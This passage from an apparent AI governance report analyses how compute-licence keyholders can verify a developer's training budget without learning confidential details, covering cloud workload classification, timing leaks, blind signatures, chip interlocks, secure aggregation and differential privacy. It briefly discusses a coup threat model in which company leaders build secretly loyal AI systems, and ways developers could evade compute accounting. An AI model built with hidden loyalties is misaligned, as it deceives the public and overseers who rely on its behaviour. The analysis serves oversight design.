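Most of Belfield's items do not come from a meter, however. Keyholders can read A's safety plan, argue over it and refuse to sign without seeing a daily total. They also exercise judgment when they choose the gate threshold and the budget, even if a machine then applies the rule. They do lose the chance to notice something odd that nobody thought of when writing the rule, though an auditor with fuller access could make up for part of that. So the premise is sound for metered data, where few details affect the vote, but it would not justify withholding the safety plan.

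**Who gains from finer data.** Finer data could help people guard against a coup, as well as helping rivals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group might seize a state using AI far more capable than today's. The leaders of an AI company could reserve the best system for themselves, or build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Either way, they would need few human helpers, so fewer people could refuse or reveal the plan. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that AI projects disclose who is using their systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that others can notice illegitimate use and intervene.

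Suppose A's usage climbs after its main run but never shows the daily peak that customers create. A's executives may be running a huge number of copies of the new model on a project of their own. B would find this commercially interesting, but for everyone else it could be a warning. If keyholders learned only that A was "within budget", and nobody else learned more, the scheme would shelter the developer that most needed watching. Forethought is concerned with what such secrecy might do to everyone else, whereas Coe and Vaynman are concerned with what exposure does to the party under inspection.

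The two can be partly reconciled, because Forethought proposes sharing details only with trusted recipients where publication would threaten national security, enable misuse or endanger intellectual property. The recipients would be a significant number of the company's own employees, officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors would need deep enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are justified. Forethought lists allied countries as a further option but does not include rival companies.

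Metered data would also be weak evidence of a plot. Training a model with a hidden loyalty need not take more FLOP than training an honest one, and a burst of internal use could be ordinary research. The danger of a coup is therefore a good reason for someone outside A to see detailed usage, along with an explanation of what it was for, but a poor reason to show that usage to B. It is also a reason to have several such outsiders, because Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely plotters, and an auditor who answered to one might keep quiet.

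The least certain premise is that A's claim can be checked without the detail. Harack and colleagues point out that it is easy to prove that something exists but hard to prove that it doesn't, and that a verifier may need a great deal of evidence to believe a negative claim. A's claim to have stayed below the gate is a negative claim, so somebody apparently has to look at the 56 or more units that A must account for as other work, and know about all of A's chips.

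The INF sensor shows that a narrow check can be enough to answer a narrow question. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar idea for chips, a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen ones. A late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with a run that A has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation. Frequent challenges would still reveal much of A's schedule, so this check is better suited to an auditor than to B.

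Using an auditor raises the question of trust again. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party who reveals only whether a state is complying would remove the trade-off in principle, but each side may suspect the third party of bias or fear that the other side has infiltrated it, as happened with the UN inspectors in Iraq. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore sees particular value in hardware checks where no third party has everyone's trust. It also reports that experts disagree widely on whether such checks could work between states. Optimists estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it can't be done.

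Someone could accept all three premises and still worry that telling keyholders less would concentrate power elsewhere. An auditor who sees everything and reports only "yes" or "no" would hold much of the power that the keyholders are meant to share. If A bribed the auditor to report "yes", five honest keyholders would sign. The keyholders could instead appoint two auditors who must agree, and let someone open the detailed records if something looks suspicious. Under the same 5% assumption, this would still usefully reduce the chance of a leak, from 23% with five keyholders to about 10% with two auditors.

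The argument supports a weaker conclusion than its last line suggests. Keyholders should not routinely receive metered detail that is irrelevant to their vote, as long as auditors they jointly chose can examine the withheld detail.

### Who would receive what

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 set a precedent for giving different recipients different amounts of detail. Sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or expose disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They would still share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. Belfield applies this division fact by fact, but only to the public and home governments. The table extends his approach to keyholders and adds the facts that meters produce. In the table, "nobody" means nobody outside A under ordinary circumstances.

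| Fact about A's run | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it stayed within its budget | Keyholders | The licence depends on it |
| Whether the count covered all relevant chips | Keyholders, as a yes or no | A total means little if A can leave chips out |
| Expected capabilities, risks and planned safety tests | Keyholders | They can't judge the run without them |
| Whether the data include biological sequences | Keyholders | It affects the risk and reveals little about A's sources |
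| Approximate start date | Keyholders | Testers and officials need time to prepare |
| Exact total, chip count and dates | Neutral auditor | Together they reveal utilization and schedule |
| Location and ownership of clusters | Neutral auditor | They help to show that no site is missing, but may be militarily sensitive |
| Details of security measures | Neutral auditor; keyholders learn whether they are adequate | The details would help an attacker |
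| Who uses A's most capable models, for what, and with how much compute | At least two neutral auditors | It could expose preparations for a coup |
| Daily totals and second-by-second power readings | Nobody | They show setbacks and the end of training |
| Number formats and traffic between individual chips | Nobody | They reveal methods, and no vote depends on them |

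## Reporting only what the approval decision needs

Telling keyholders only whether A stayed within its budget is an example of minimal-disclosure reporting, which gives each recipient only the information it needs to do its job. The report's designer chooses which fields to include, how coarse to make the figures, how often to send the report, and who handles the data before the keyholders see the result.

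The fields, coarseness and frequency together limit how much information a report can convey, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reading given to three figures can take about 1,000 values, so it conveys up to about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10).

| Report on a 90-day run | Most it can convey |
|---|---|
| 90 daily readings, three figures each | About 900 bits |
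| Three monthly totals, three figures each | About 30 bits |
| One quarterly total, three figures | About 10 bits |
| One quarterly total, placed in one of five bands | 2.3 bits |
| One yes or no a quarter | 1 bit |

Real reports usually convey less than this. After a week of readings at 1.73 units, B learns very little from another 1.73. If keyholders already expect a developer to comply 98% of the time, the yes-or-no answer carries only about 0.14 bits on average. Bits also measure the amount of information, not its value. B would rather learn the single bit of whether A has finished training than hundreds of bits about chip temperatures.

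The one-bit report can hide metering faults. If a fault made A's meters miss half the work from the second month on, daily readings would show a sudden drop, but the one-bit answer would still be "within budget". Somebody other than the keyholders therefore has to see more than one bit.

### Cloud companies as the go-between

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies should fill this role for governments, using information they mostly hold already. A cloud company would secure the developer's models, record its usage, check what it was doing, and cut off its access if it broke the rules. The checking consists of compute accounting and workload classification.

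Compute accounting estimates how much compute a customer has used. The simpler method takes the chip count and hours from the customer's bill and assumes a utilization rate. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the company bases its charges on them. A more accurate method uses hardware measurements, such as chip counter readings, memory traffic and power draw.

Like any metered total, the result is only an upper limit on the compute used in a single training run, and the run may be much smaller. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) estimate that developing a model takes two to four times the compute of the training run itself, which for A would mean between 312 and 624 units. But the upper limit is enough to clear most customers. A customer that has bought less than 100 units in total can't have crossed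 a 100-unit gate with that company's chips, so the company doesn't need to check further.

For the few customers above that level, the company would classify the workload:

1. It lists the hardware set-ups it offers that are large enough to train a frontier model.
2. It collects readings from known workloads on those set-ups.
3. It uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Signs of frontier training include tens of thousands of chips, steady utilization, regular traffic between machines and little contact with the internet.
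4. It verifies each relevant customer's identity, asks what the customer intends to run, compares the answer with the readings, and follows up anything that doesn't fit.

None of this requires access to the customer's code or data. In six interviews, cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such readings to improve their services. Earlier research classifiers had reached 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when the result goes to a regulator. False alarms also harm confidentiality, because each one sends a regulator details about a customer that did nothing reportable. A 5% error rate means ten mistakes among 200 large workloads. The 98.2% accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari reached would cut that to about four, if it held up in commercial data centres.

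Heim and colleagues don't discuss keyholders, so the last column of this table extends their scheme.

| Information | Cloud company | Government | Keyholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, chip count and hours | Already holds it | On request, or where the law requires a report | Nothing |
| Power, network traffic and chip utilization | Often holds it | Only for enforcement or legal proceedings | Nothing |
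| Code, training data and settings | Doesn't look, unless the customer agrees or the law compels it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whether a run broke the rules | Works it out | Learns of suspected violations | Yes or no |

The paper suggests that cloud companies might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would keep most customers' usage out of government files. But each report would then amount to an accusation, and a company might hesitate to make one against a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

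A customer could also split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large total. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last one, so with a threshold just above current models, a developer would have to spread a run over more than ten companies. That reasoning doesn't cover A, whose 156 units would fit under the gate if split between just two companies. Heim and colleagues also recommend watching the rate of use as well as the total, which would catch A more easily, since two clusters of 25,000 chips are still conspicuous. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both lists, though they would want guidance from the US competition authorities first.

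The scheme is weakest for developers that own their data centres, because the cloud company and the developer are then the same firm, or close partners, with a shared interest in underreporting. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protection and rules like those for corporations that run their own banks.

Much of the later work tries to reduce this dependence on the company's honesty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that accounting based on declared chips and tasks may miss deliberate misstatement. O'Gara and colleagues describe meters and workload classifiers built into the hardware, which would give the recipient more confidence that a report came from the chips it describes. The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could also support a one-bit report, in the form of a single signed statement that a set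 of chips ran no AI workloads in a given month.

Other proposals keep the cloud company but add a check on it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate this as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and US export rules do not yet cover cloud access. Ansari rates the companies' existing records as deployable now, though incomplete. The scheme can also limit what the recipient may demand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests releasing data only when a developer chooses to prove something, so that a regulator gains no power to monitor chips remotely. Under the same rule for keyholders, B could refuse to sign without proof but could never fetch a reading itself.

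### When the date gives the run away

A message can leak information through its timing even if its contents reveal almost nothing. Suppose A's run begins on 1 January and ends on 31 March. At 1.73 units a day, it passes the 100-unit gate on day 58, which is 27 February. If the meters alert the keyholders that day, B can divide 100 by 1.73 and count back to find that the run began on 1 January.

B needs only a rough estimate of A's rate for this. If B knows about the 50,000 chips and guesses that utilization is between 30% and 50%, it can place the start between mid-December and mid-January. An alert that could come on any of 90 days, or not at all, conveys up to 6.5 bits, while the same fact in a quarterly report conveys at most one.

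Early warnings would reveal more about A's workload. Egan and Heim recommend that cloud companies set them at 50% and 80% of a threshold, which A would reach on days 29 and 47. If keyholders received both warnings, B could estimate when A started without knowing A's rate in advance. A uses 30 units in the 18 days between the warnings, or about 1.67 units a day. At that rate, the first 50 units would take 30 days, so B could estimate the start date to within two days. The warnings do no harm in Egan and Heim's scheme because they go to a company that already knows its customer's usage.

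Requests leak information in the same way. If A asks for 40 more units on 10 March, B learns that the run will need more than A planned. If A applies for a licence and then withdraws, B may guess that something has gone wrong. Automatic messages can leak information too. Baker and colleagues describe chips that periodically send certificates of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation comes back in time. If keyholders handled those confirmations, they could see from the traffic which chips were active, even if they couldn't read the certificates.

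### Hiding the dates, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is for every developer to report on the same fixed dates, even if it has nothing to report. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export authorities already require certain approved data-centre operators to report twice a year. With quarterly reports, keyholders would learn on 31 March that A had passed 100 units, and B could no longer work out the day on which A did so.

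Reporting only on fixed dates causes delay. Between 27 February and 31 March, A would do another 56 units of work, and a run that crossed the gate just after a reporting date could stay unreported for almost three months. The delay hardly matters for an approved run, because the chips stop when the budget runs out, but it matters a great deal for an unapproved one. A sensible design would therefore send routine reports on fixed dates but report a breach immediately. As long as the meters work, an honest developer never triggers the breach alarm, so the alarm leaks nothing about honest developers.

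Keyholders could treat requests similarly by voting on all of them on one day each quarter. If a licence allowed a start at any time in the following quarter, B would learn that A planned a run for early in the year but not that it began on 1 January. A developer that missed the date would have to wait for the next vote, and 50,000 idle chips cost A about $2.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. A would probably apply early, sometimes for runs that it later dropped, so keyholders would have to judge several less settled plans at once. Batching also hides which developer made which request only if several apply together, and few developers train models this large.

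A standing budget would reveal even less to the keyholders. Instead of asking for each run, A would receive an allowance of, say, 600 units for the year, and the meters would count it down as they do a single licence. Keyholders would see one request a year and nothing about when A trained. But they would also lose their vote on individual models, and A could spend all 600 units on one run almost four times the size of the one in the example.

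A cap on each run would help only if the chips could detect where one run ended and the next began. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that halt after 10^26 FLOP. A developer could save its half-trained model and load it again as a "new" workload, so the paper suggests a three-month delay to slow this down. A's 90-day run would then take about 180 days. The delay would also hold up a developer whose next workload really was new.

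Budget bands are a milder measure. A would round its request for 180 units up to a standard band, such as 100 to 200, so B couldn't tell whether A needed 180 or 120. But the licence has to allow the top of the band, which gives A 20 more units than it needs. If the next band ran from 200 to 400, a developer that needed 210 would get almost twice that. Narrower bands waste less but reveal more. If a usage report showed that A had used between 80% and 100% of its 180 units, B could put the total between 144 and 180. If B also knew the chip count and the length of the run, it could put A's utilization between 37% and 46%.

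Fixed dates with an immediate breach alarm seem to offer the best trade-off of these measures, since keyholders lose little information they could act on. Batches and bands withhold more of that information but still let keyholders vote. A standing budget hides the most, but it removes the decision that keyholders exist to make.

### Signing a licence without seeing it

Even with batches and bands, keyholders still see the licence itself, including the identity numbers of A's chips. In 1982, the cryptographer David Chaum described a way to avoid this, which he called a blind signature. He wanted a bank to be able to sign electronic banknotes without seeing their serial numbers, so that it couldn't trace who had spent them. He compared this to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the bank never sees.

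The classic version uses RSA, a common signature scheme. Each keyholder publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All results are remainders after division by N. The numbers are chosen so that raising something to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original. For developer A and one keyholder, the steps are:

1. A writes the licence and hashes it to a number, m.
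2. A picks a random number, r, and sends the keyholder m × r^e. The random factor hides m.
3. The keyholder raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals m^d × r.
4. A divides by r. What remains, m^d, is an ordinary signature on the licence.
5. A's chip raises the signature to the power e, gets m, and checks that it matches the licence's hash.

With toy values of N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, suppose m is 5 and r is 2. A multiplies 5 by 2^3 to get 40, then sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The keyholder returns 28, the remainder of 7^7. A divides this by r to get 14. The chip computes 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching m. The keyholder has seen only the 7, which could have come from a different licence with a different r. Real values of N have more than 600 digits.

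If three of five keyholders must sign, A can repeat the exchange with three of them, using a new r each time. A could hide its chip count by putting all 50,000 licences under one Merkle root and having the keyholders sign the root.

Keyholders who can't see the licence need separate proof that the request is within the rules, because they might be signing a budget of 18,000 units instead of 180. Digital cash solves this problem for amounts by having the bank use a different key for each denomination, so a signature made with the one-dollar key is worth one dollar, whatever is written on the note. Keyholders could likewise have one key per budget band, and the chips would set their allowance according to which key was used. Masayuki Abe and Eiichiro Fujisaki proposed a variant in 1996 that leaves part of the message visible, such as an expiry date, and hides the rest. For anything else, A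 would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof, such as a range proof that the hidden budget is below a limit.

None of these methods can show that a run is safe. Keyholders would still have to read A's safety plan and somehow link the hidden licence to it. Otherwise A could win approval for a harmless model and use the licence for another. Keyholders also know who sent each request and when, so A would still need batching to hide its schedule. And because they can't match a licence to the request it came from, they couldn't easily cancel one they regretted signing. The benefit to A is fairly narrow, since only the identities of its chips and the date it uses the licence stay hidden.

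Blind signatures are in everyday use elsewhere. Apple devices, for example, use them to show websites that a visitor is genuine without identifying the person. There may be a proposal to apply them to compute licences, but none is widely known. Petrie's licensing designs use ordinary signatures on licences that the regulator can read.

### Confidentiality in current AI law

No law yet provides for keyholders, but the EU and some US states already limit who may receive details about training. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act obliges the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work and must delete it once they no longer need it, which is close to a legal rule of minimal disclosure. The article also lets the Commission and member states share confidential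 information with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality agreement. This provision might cover a foreign regulator acting as a keyholder, but not a rival such as B.

The Act also reveals the timing of a run to the Commission, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold or learning that its model will reach it. A's run would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its sixth day, so A would have to notify the Commission by 20 January at the latest. This does limited harm because the Commission must keep A's trade secrets confidential and does not train competing models.

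The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that marks each entry as intended for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model, or some combination of them. Authorities get the information only on request. The form records a model's size both as a figure and as a broad band, so some recipients can receive the band alone. Training compute goes to authorities but not to companies that build on the model.

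California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, from which they may remove trade secrets if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law does not require metered usage reports. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

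In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that resembled some of the designs above. Developers would have reported every quarter on any run above 10^26 FLOP that they planned for the next six months, so the reports would have followed a fixed schedule and given only a rough idea of when a run would start. The bureau also wanted to know how developers protected their models from cyberattack. Belfield quotes its reason, which was that the government could not rely on a model without knowing that it was robust. The rule, based on Executive Order 14110, never took effect.

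Its nearest successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is voluntary and applies to finished models. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that the White House intends to keep the review framework secret. She argues that secrecy should protect specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review, and she wants the government to publish statistics every year. Keyholders could likewise publish the gate, the reporting dates and the number of requests they approve. But so few developers are above the gate that an entry such as "one approval, first quarter" might identify A.

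## Attesting totals without showing the parts

Bands and fixed reporting dates protect developer A by making its reports vaguer. A total can protect A and still be exact, because it doesn't show the numbers that were added. An aggregated attestation is a signed statement of a total that leaves out the parts. How much it hides depends on what the meters add together.

Suppose A's 50,000 chips are at two sites, which used 94 and 62 of its 156 units. In the same quarter, B used 73 units and a third developer, C, used 40.

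| Adding over | Figure that keyholders see | What it hides | What B can still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 94 and 62 units, one figure per site | Failed or slow chips, and how A divides a run among machines | The relative size of A's sites |
| Sites | 156 units for A | How A spreads its work between places | A's approximate model size |
| Time | One figure a quarter instead of 90 | Outages and the end of the main run | A's average rate |
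| Developers | 269 units for all three | Which developer did what | A's and C's combined use, 196 units |

Keyholders vote on one developer at a time, so they can use the first three kinds of total but have little use for the fourth, a total over developers. It can't show whether A kept to its budget. A total under 100 units would show that no developer had crossed the gate, but a total of 269 doesn't establish that any did, because three developers using about 90 units each would produce the same figure. A total over developers could also show whether several countries together were keeping to a treaty ceiling.

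### From chip counts to one signed total

Simply adding up the meters on A's chips gives the compute of everything they did, whereas the gate concerns the compute behind one model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, outline a way to count only the work that could have influenced a particular result. It relies on an "interlock", a component inside each chip's tamper-proof enclosure that all incoming and outgoing data must pass through. The count works like this:

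1. A switches each chip off and on again to erase any leftover data. The chip's interlock picks a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
2. When a chip sends a result to another chip, its interlock attaches a log, which works as a receipt. The log has one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the result, with that chip's count so far.
3. The receiving interlock copies any lines it doesn't have. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
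4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log. The sum of the lines is the compute behind the model.

Keeping a line for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a running total, chip 2 would send back a total of 3,000, and chip 1 would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate lines, the log lists 2,000 for chip 1 and 1,000 for chip 2, which add up to the correct 3,000 however often the chips exchange results.

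A could still cheat by loading a half-trained model from another cluster as "training data" with a count of zero. The interlocks therefore hash everything that enters and log the hash and the amount of data. An auditor can later confirm that the hash belongs to a file they inspected and found to be written by people. The interlocks let in small amounts of data without explanation, but log them so that they can't add up unnoticed.

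The method can also miss work whose results a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. This could matter for a developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning.

The log is small, about 30 megabytes for a million chips. The harder engineering problem may be the interlock, because nearly all of a chip's traffic would have to go through it. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would reduce performance. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, plus another four years for it to spread widely enough.

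### What the list of chips gives away

Keyholders don't need to see the log. The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could reduce it to a statement that the model took less compute than some limit, and only that statement would have to leave A's premises.

If the detailed certificate did reach B, hiding the counts would not be enough. B could infer from a log with 50,000 session numbers that about 50,000 chips took part. Encrypting the log wouldn't help much, because each line takes about 28 bytes and B could work out the same number from the file's size of 1.4 megabytes. The log might also expose A's two-day outage. If A restarted every chip and resumed from a saved copy of the model, each chip would appear under two session numbers, and the log would grow to about 100,000 lines.

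Summary nodes would shorten the list. Petrie and Aarne suggest that machines in the middle of the network could add up the counts from a group of chips and pass on a single line. With 1,000 chips to a node, A's log would have 50 lines. But if one chip reported through two nodes, the sum would count its work twice, and nobody could detect the error from the summaries. The groups would also have to vary in size, or B could multiply 50 by 1,000 to get A's chip count. Padding every developer's file to the same length would be simpler.

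Fleet size can leak from other parts of the scheme too. Before A's chips can exchange encrypted data, they need one another's public keys. In one version of the design, an outside authority supplies these keys and approves the list of chips that may communicate. If the keyholders ran that authority, they would receive a map of A's cluster. To avoid this, the chips could look up the keys in a table stored on site. Petrie and colleagues think early versions of the hardware would need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns each device and where it is. A neutral auditor could hold that register so that B never sees it.

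### Masks that cancel in the sum

One of A's own guarantee processors can add up A's chips, but it's harder to find someone to add up the figures of three rivals. Secure aggregation lets the rivals compute the total without revealing their separate figures. Each participant adds random numbers, called masks, to its figure before sending it. The masks are chosen so that they cancel in the total.

In this example, all results are remainders after division by 1,000, so 1,223 becomes 223 and −101 becomes 899. Each pair of developers first agrees on a secret random number. A and B pick 412, A and C pick 655, and B and C pick 238. In each pair, one developer adds the number and the other subtracts it.

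| Developer | True figure | Masks | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 156 | + 412 + 655 | 223 |
| B | 73 | − 412 + 238 | 899 |
| C | 40 | − 655 − 238 | 147 |

The three figures sent add up to 1,269, which is 269 modulo 1,000. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out of the total. A keyholder who sees only A's 223 learns nothing about A's real figure, which could be anything from 0 to 999 depending on the masks.

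The developers need new masks for every report. If A reused its masks and sent 233 the next quarter, everyone would know that its use had risen by exactly 10 units. The meter also has to apply the masks itself or sign the hidden reading first. Otherwise, A could send any figure it liked.

A could use the same method for its two sites if they were in different countries and neither government wanted the other's keyholder to see its share. The site meters would mask and sign 94 and 62, and the keyholders would get the total, 156, without having to trust A's arithmetic.

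### What tests on electricity meters found

Secure aggregation has already run on real electricity meters. Smart meters record a household's use every 15 or 30 minutes, which can reveal when people are at home, when they eat and which appliances they own. In 2009, the Dutch Senate blocked a law making the meters compulsory, partly over privacy. But grid operators mostly need totals, such as the consumption of all homes on one substation.

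Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid* (2011), proposed four protocols for this. The one with the lowest overhead resembles the example above. Each pair of meters agrees on a secret key once, then hashes it with the reading's sequence number to get a new mask for each reading. A masked reading takes up no more space than an ordinary one. In a software test with 100 meters, setting up the shared keys took about 1.4 seconds per meter, and each later set of masks took less than a millisecond.

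Defend and Kursawe then tested the protocol on 100 real meters with a manufacturer and a Dutch utility, and reported the results in *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid* (2013). A meter's processor load rose from 30.02% to 30.11% when it joined a group of 50. But the central computer sent each meter all its keys in a single message, which limited groups to 27 meters. Collecting six readings from each of the 100 meters took about seven minutes, almost all of it due to the communication line and the central computer. The researchers spent much longer persuading the industry than running the tests, and first made progress by explaining the protocol with Lego bricks.

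AI chips have far more computing power to spare than a household meter, so processing cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The electricity work exposed other weaknesses that would matter more:

- **One missing reading ruins the total.** If C's figure never arrives, its masks stay in the sum and the result is meaningless. This would stop A from quietly leaving out a chip on the agreed list, but chips also fail honestly. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Hoepman (2017), in *Privacy Friendly Aggregation*, and Eibl, Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Küpçü (2021), in *AggFT*, have since designed protocols that tolerate failures.
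- **Large groups need many keys.** If each of A's 50,000 chips shared a key with every other, they would need about 1.25 billion keys. Summary nodes are a better way to add up chips, with masks kept for a handful of sites or developers.
- **An organiser can invent members.** Defend and Kursawe warn that an operator could spy on one household by filling its group with "ghost" meters whose readings it already knows. A fake AI developer would be easier to spot than a fake household, but participants would still need to check the list.
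- **Staying out can backfire.** Kursawe and colleagues point out that if a single household refuses to take part, the operator can subtract everyone else's total from the substation's own reading and get that household's use exactly.

The substation reading helps catch cheats because it shows whether the household meters add up to the electricity delivered. AI keyholders have no equally good check. A data centre's electricity supply constrains its FLOP only loosely, so the sum of its chip readings could be well below the true total without looking wrong.

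Danezis, Fournet and colleagues take another approach in *Smart Meter Aggregation via Secret-Sharing* (2013), splitting each reading into random-looking shares and giving one to each of a few independent authorities. The five keyholders could play that role. A might split its 156 into 310, 742, 95, 508 and 501, which add up to 2,156, or 156 once the thousands are dropped. Each keyholder would add up the shares it got from the three developers and publish only that sum. The five sums, again without the thousands, would add up to 269. All five keyholders would have to pool their shares to recover A's figure. If C failed to report, the keyholders could still compute the total for A and B, but in this simple version a single absent keyholder would block the result.

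*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) totals one customer's readings over time, rather than readings from different participants. The meter hides each reading in a commitment and signs it. The customer calculates the bill and sends it with a proof that it follows from the signed readings and the published prices, so the supplier learns only the amount due. For simple tariffs, the customer doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because the supplier can add up the commitments without opening them. The signed readings are also numbered in sequence, so the customer can't leave out expensive ones.

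If every FLOP had the same price, the "bill" would be A's total. A site meter that signed hourly readings would produce 2,160 of them in 90 days, and keyholders could check that all were present and added up to the right total without seeing any single hour. The readings would have to come from site meters, because if every chip signed its own, the number of signatures would again reveal the size of the fleet. The basic scheme guarantees privacy only if the meter doesn't secretly cooperate with the supplier, but Rial and Danezis offer variants that protect the customer even if it does. A developer whose meters came from a rival state would probably insist on one of those variants.

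### Three developers are too few

Even though the masks work in the example with A, B and C, A can subtract its own 156 units from the total of 269 and learn that B and C used 113 between them. If A and C pool their figures, they learn that B used 73. No cryptography can prevent this, because the developers need only their own figures and the total they were meant to receive.

B can estimate A's usage nearly as well without an accomplice. It subtracts its own 73 units from the total and knows that A and C used 196. If B believes that C, a smaller company, used between 20 and 60 units, A must have used between 136 and 176. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that puts A's model at between 1.06 and 1.21 trillion parameters, compared with 1.14 trillion from the exact figure of 156. Publishing only the total therefore barely protects A's scale. In general, the largest developer gets the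 least protection, because the others' figures are small compared with its own.

A rival's disclosures can also expose A. If C later publishes its training compute, as Meta and DeepSeek did, B can subtract that too and get 156.

Comparing totals, which statisticians call differencing, reveals still more. If keyholders received a total of 269 units for all three developers and 229 for the two based in one country, they would know that C used 40. If a fourth developer joined the next quarter and the total rose to 330, everyone could guess that the newcomer used about 61.

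Differencing also works over time. If A published an updated 90-day total every day, B could subtract yesterday's total from today's to get the latest day's work minus the work of the day that dropped out of the window. If A's chips were idle for the 90 days before training, the dropped days would all be zero during the first 90 days of the run, so B would see 1.73 units a day, and zeros during the outage. Totals should therefore cover fixed periods and fixed groups that don't overlap.

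Group totals can reveal averages even when the groups are well separated. Kursawe and colleagues simulated a million meters in 1,000 groups, with two kinds of household mixed together. From the group totals and the number of each kind in each group, a standard regression recovered the average use of each kind with negligible error. This is helpful to a utility, but if A reported a total for each of many sites and B knew which chips each site had, B could estimate how intensively A used each type of chip.

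### Why noise doesn't rescue a small group

Differential privacy is the standard defence against this kind of inference. Instead of the exact total, the organiser publishes the total plus a random error, large enough that the result would look much the same whether or not a particular participant had contributed. Formally, for any set of possible results,

P(result with A included) ≤ e^ε × P(result with A left out)

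and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with A as without it.

A common method draws the error from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the error is

Δ ÷ ε

where Δ is the most that one participant could change the total. For household electricity this costs almost nothing. If a million homes use 10 kilowatt-hours a day on average and no home can use more than 50, the total is 10 million and the average error at ε = 1 is 50.

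Suppose no AI developer can use more than 200 units a quarter. At ε = 1, the average error is then 200 units on a true total of 269. The published figure would be wrong by at least 139 units half the time, and negative about 13% of the time. Reducing the average error to 27 units, a tenth of the total, would require an ε of about 7.4. Some results could then be more than 1,600 times as likely with A as without it, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak. Repeated reports weaken it further, because the ε values of successive quarters add up.

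Noise is more useful for hiding something small within one developer's total. A lost 3.5 units of work in its two-day outage. Noise with an average error of 3.5 units would conceal the outage at ε = 1, yet would change A's quarterly total of 156 by only about 2%. The meters would have to compare the exact total with the budget of 180 before adding the noise, so that a random error never made a developer within budget appear to exceed it. They would also have to generate the noise themselves, because otherwise A could choose an error that suited it.

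### What competition law allows

Belfield's warning about antitrust law may apply to usage totals as well as individual figures. Regulators worry that companies that know one another's output and plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. For example, if A learned that neither B nor C had a large run under way, it could delay its next model or keep its prices high.

For years, US companies had a rule of thumb for exchanging data safely. It came from a policy statement on health care that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1996. The agencies said they would not normally challenge an exchange of price or wage data if it met certain conditions. A comparison with the total for A, B and C shows how far a small group of developers is from meeting them:

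| Condition of the former safety zone | The total of 269 units |
|---|---|
| A third party collects the data | Met, if a neutral auditor does it |
| The data are more than three months old | Met only if publication waits another quarter |
| At least five contributors stand behind each statistic | Not met, with three |
| No contributor accounts for more than 25% | Not met: A has 58% and B has 27% |
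| Recipients can't identify any contributor's data | Not met, given what B can work out |

Secure aggregation could replace the third party in the first row, but it would not address the other rows. Adding two small developers would meet the condition on the number of developers but still leave A far above 25%.

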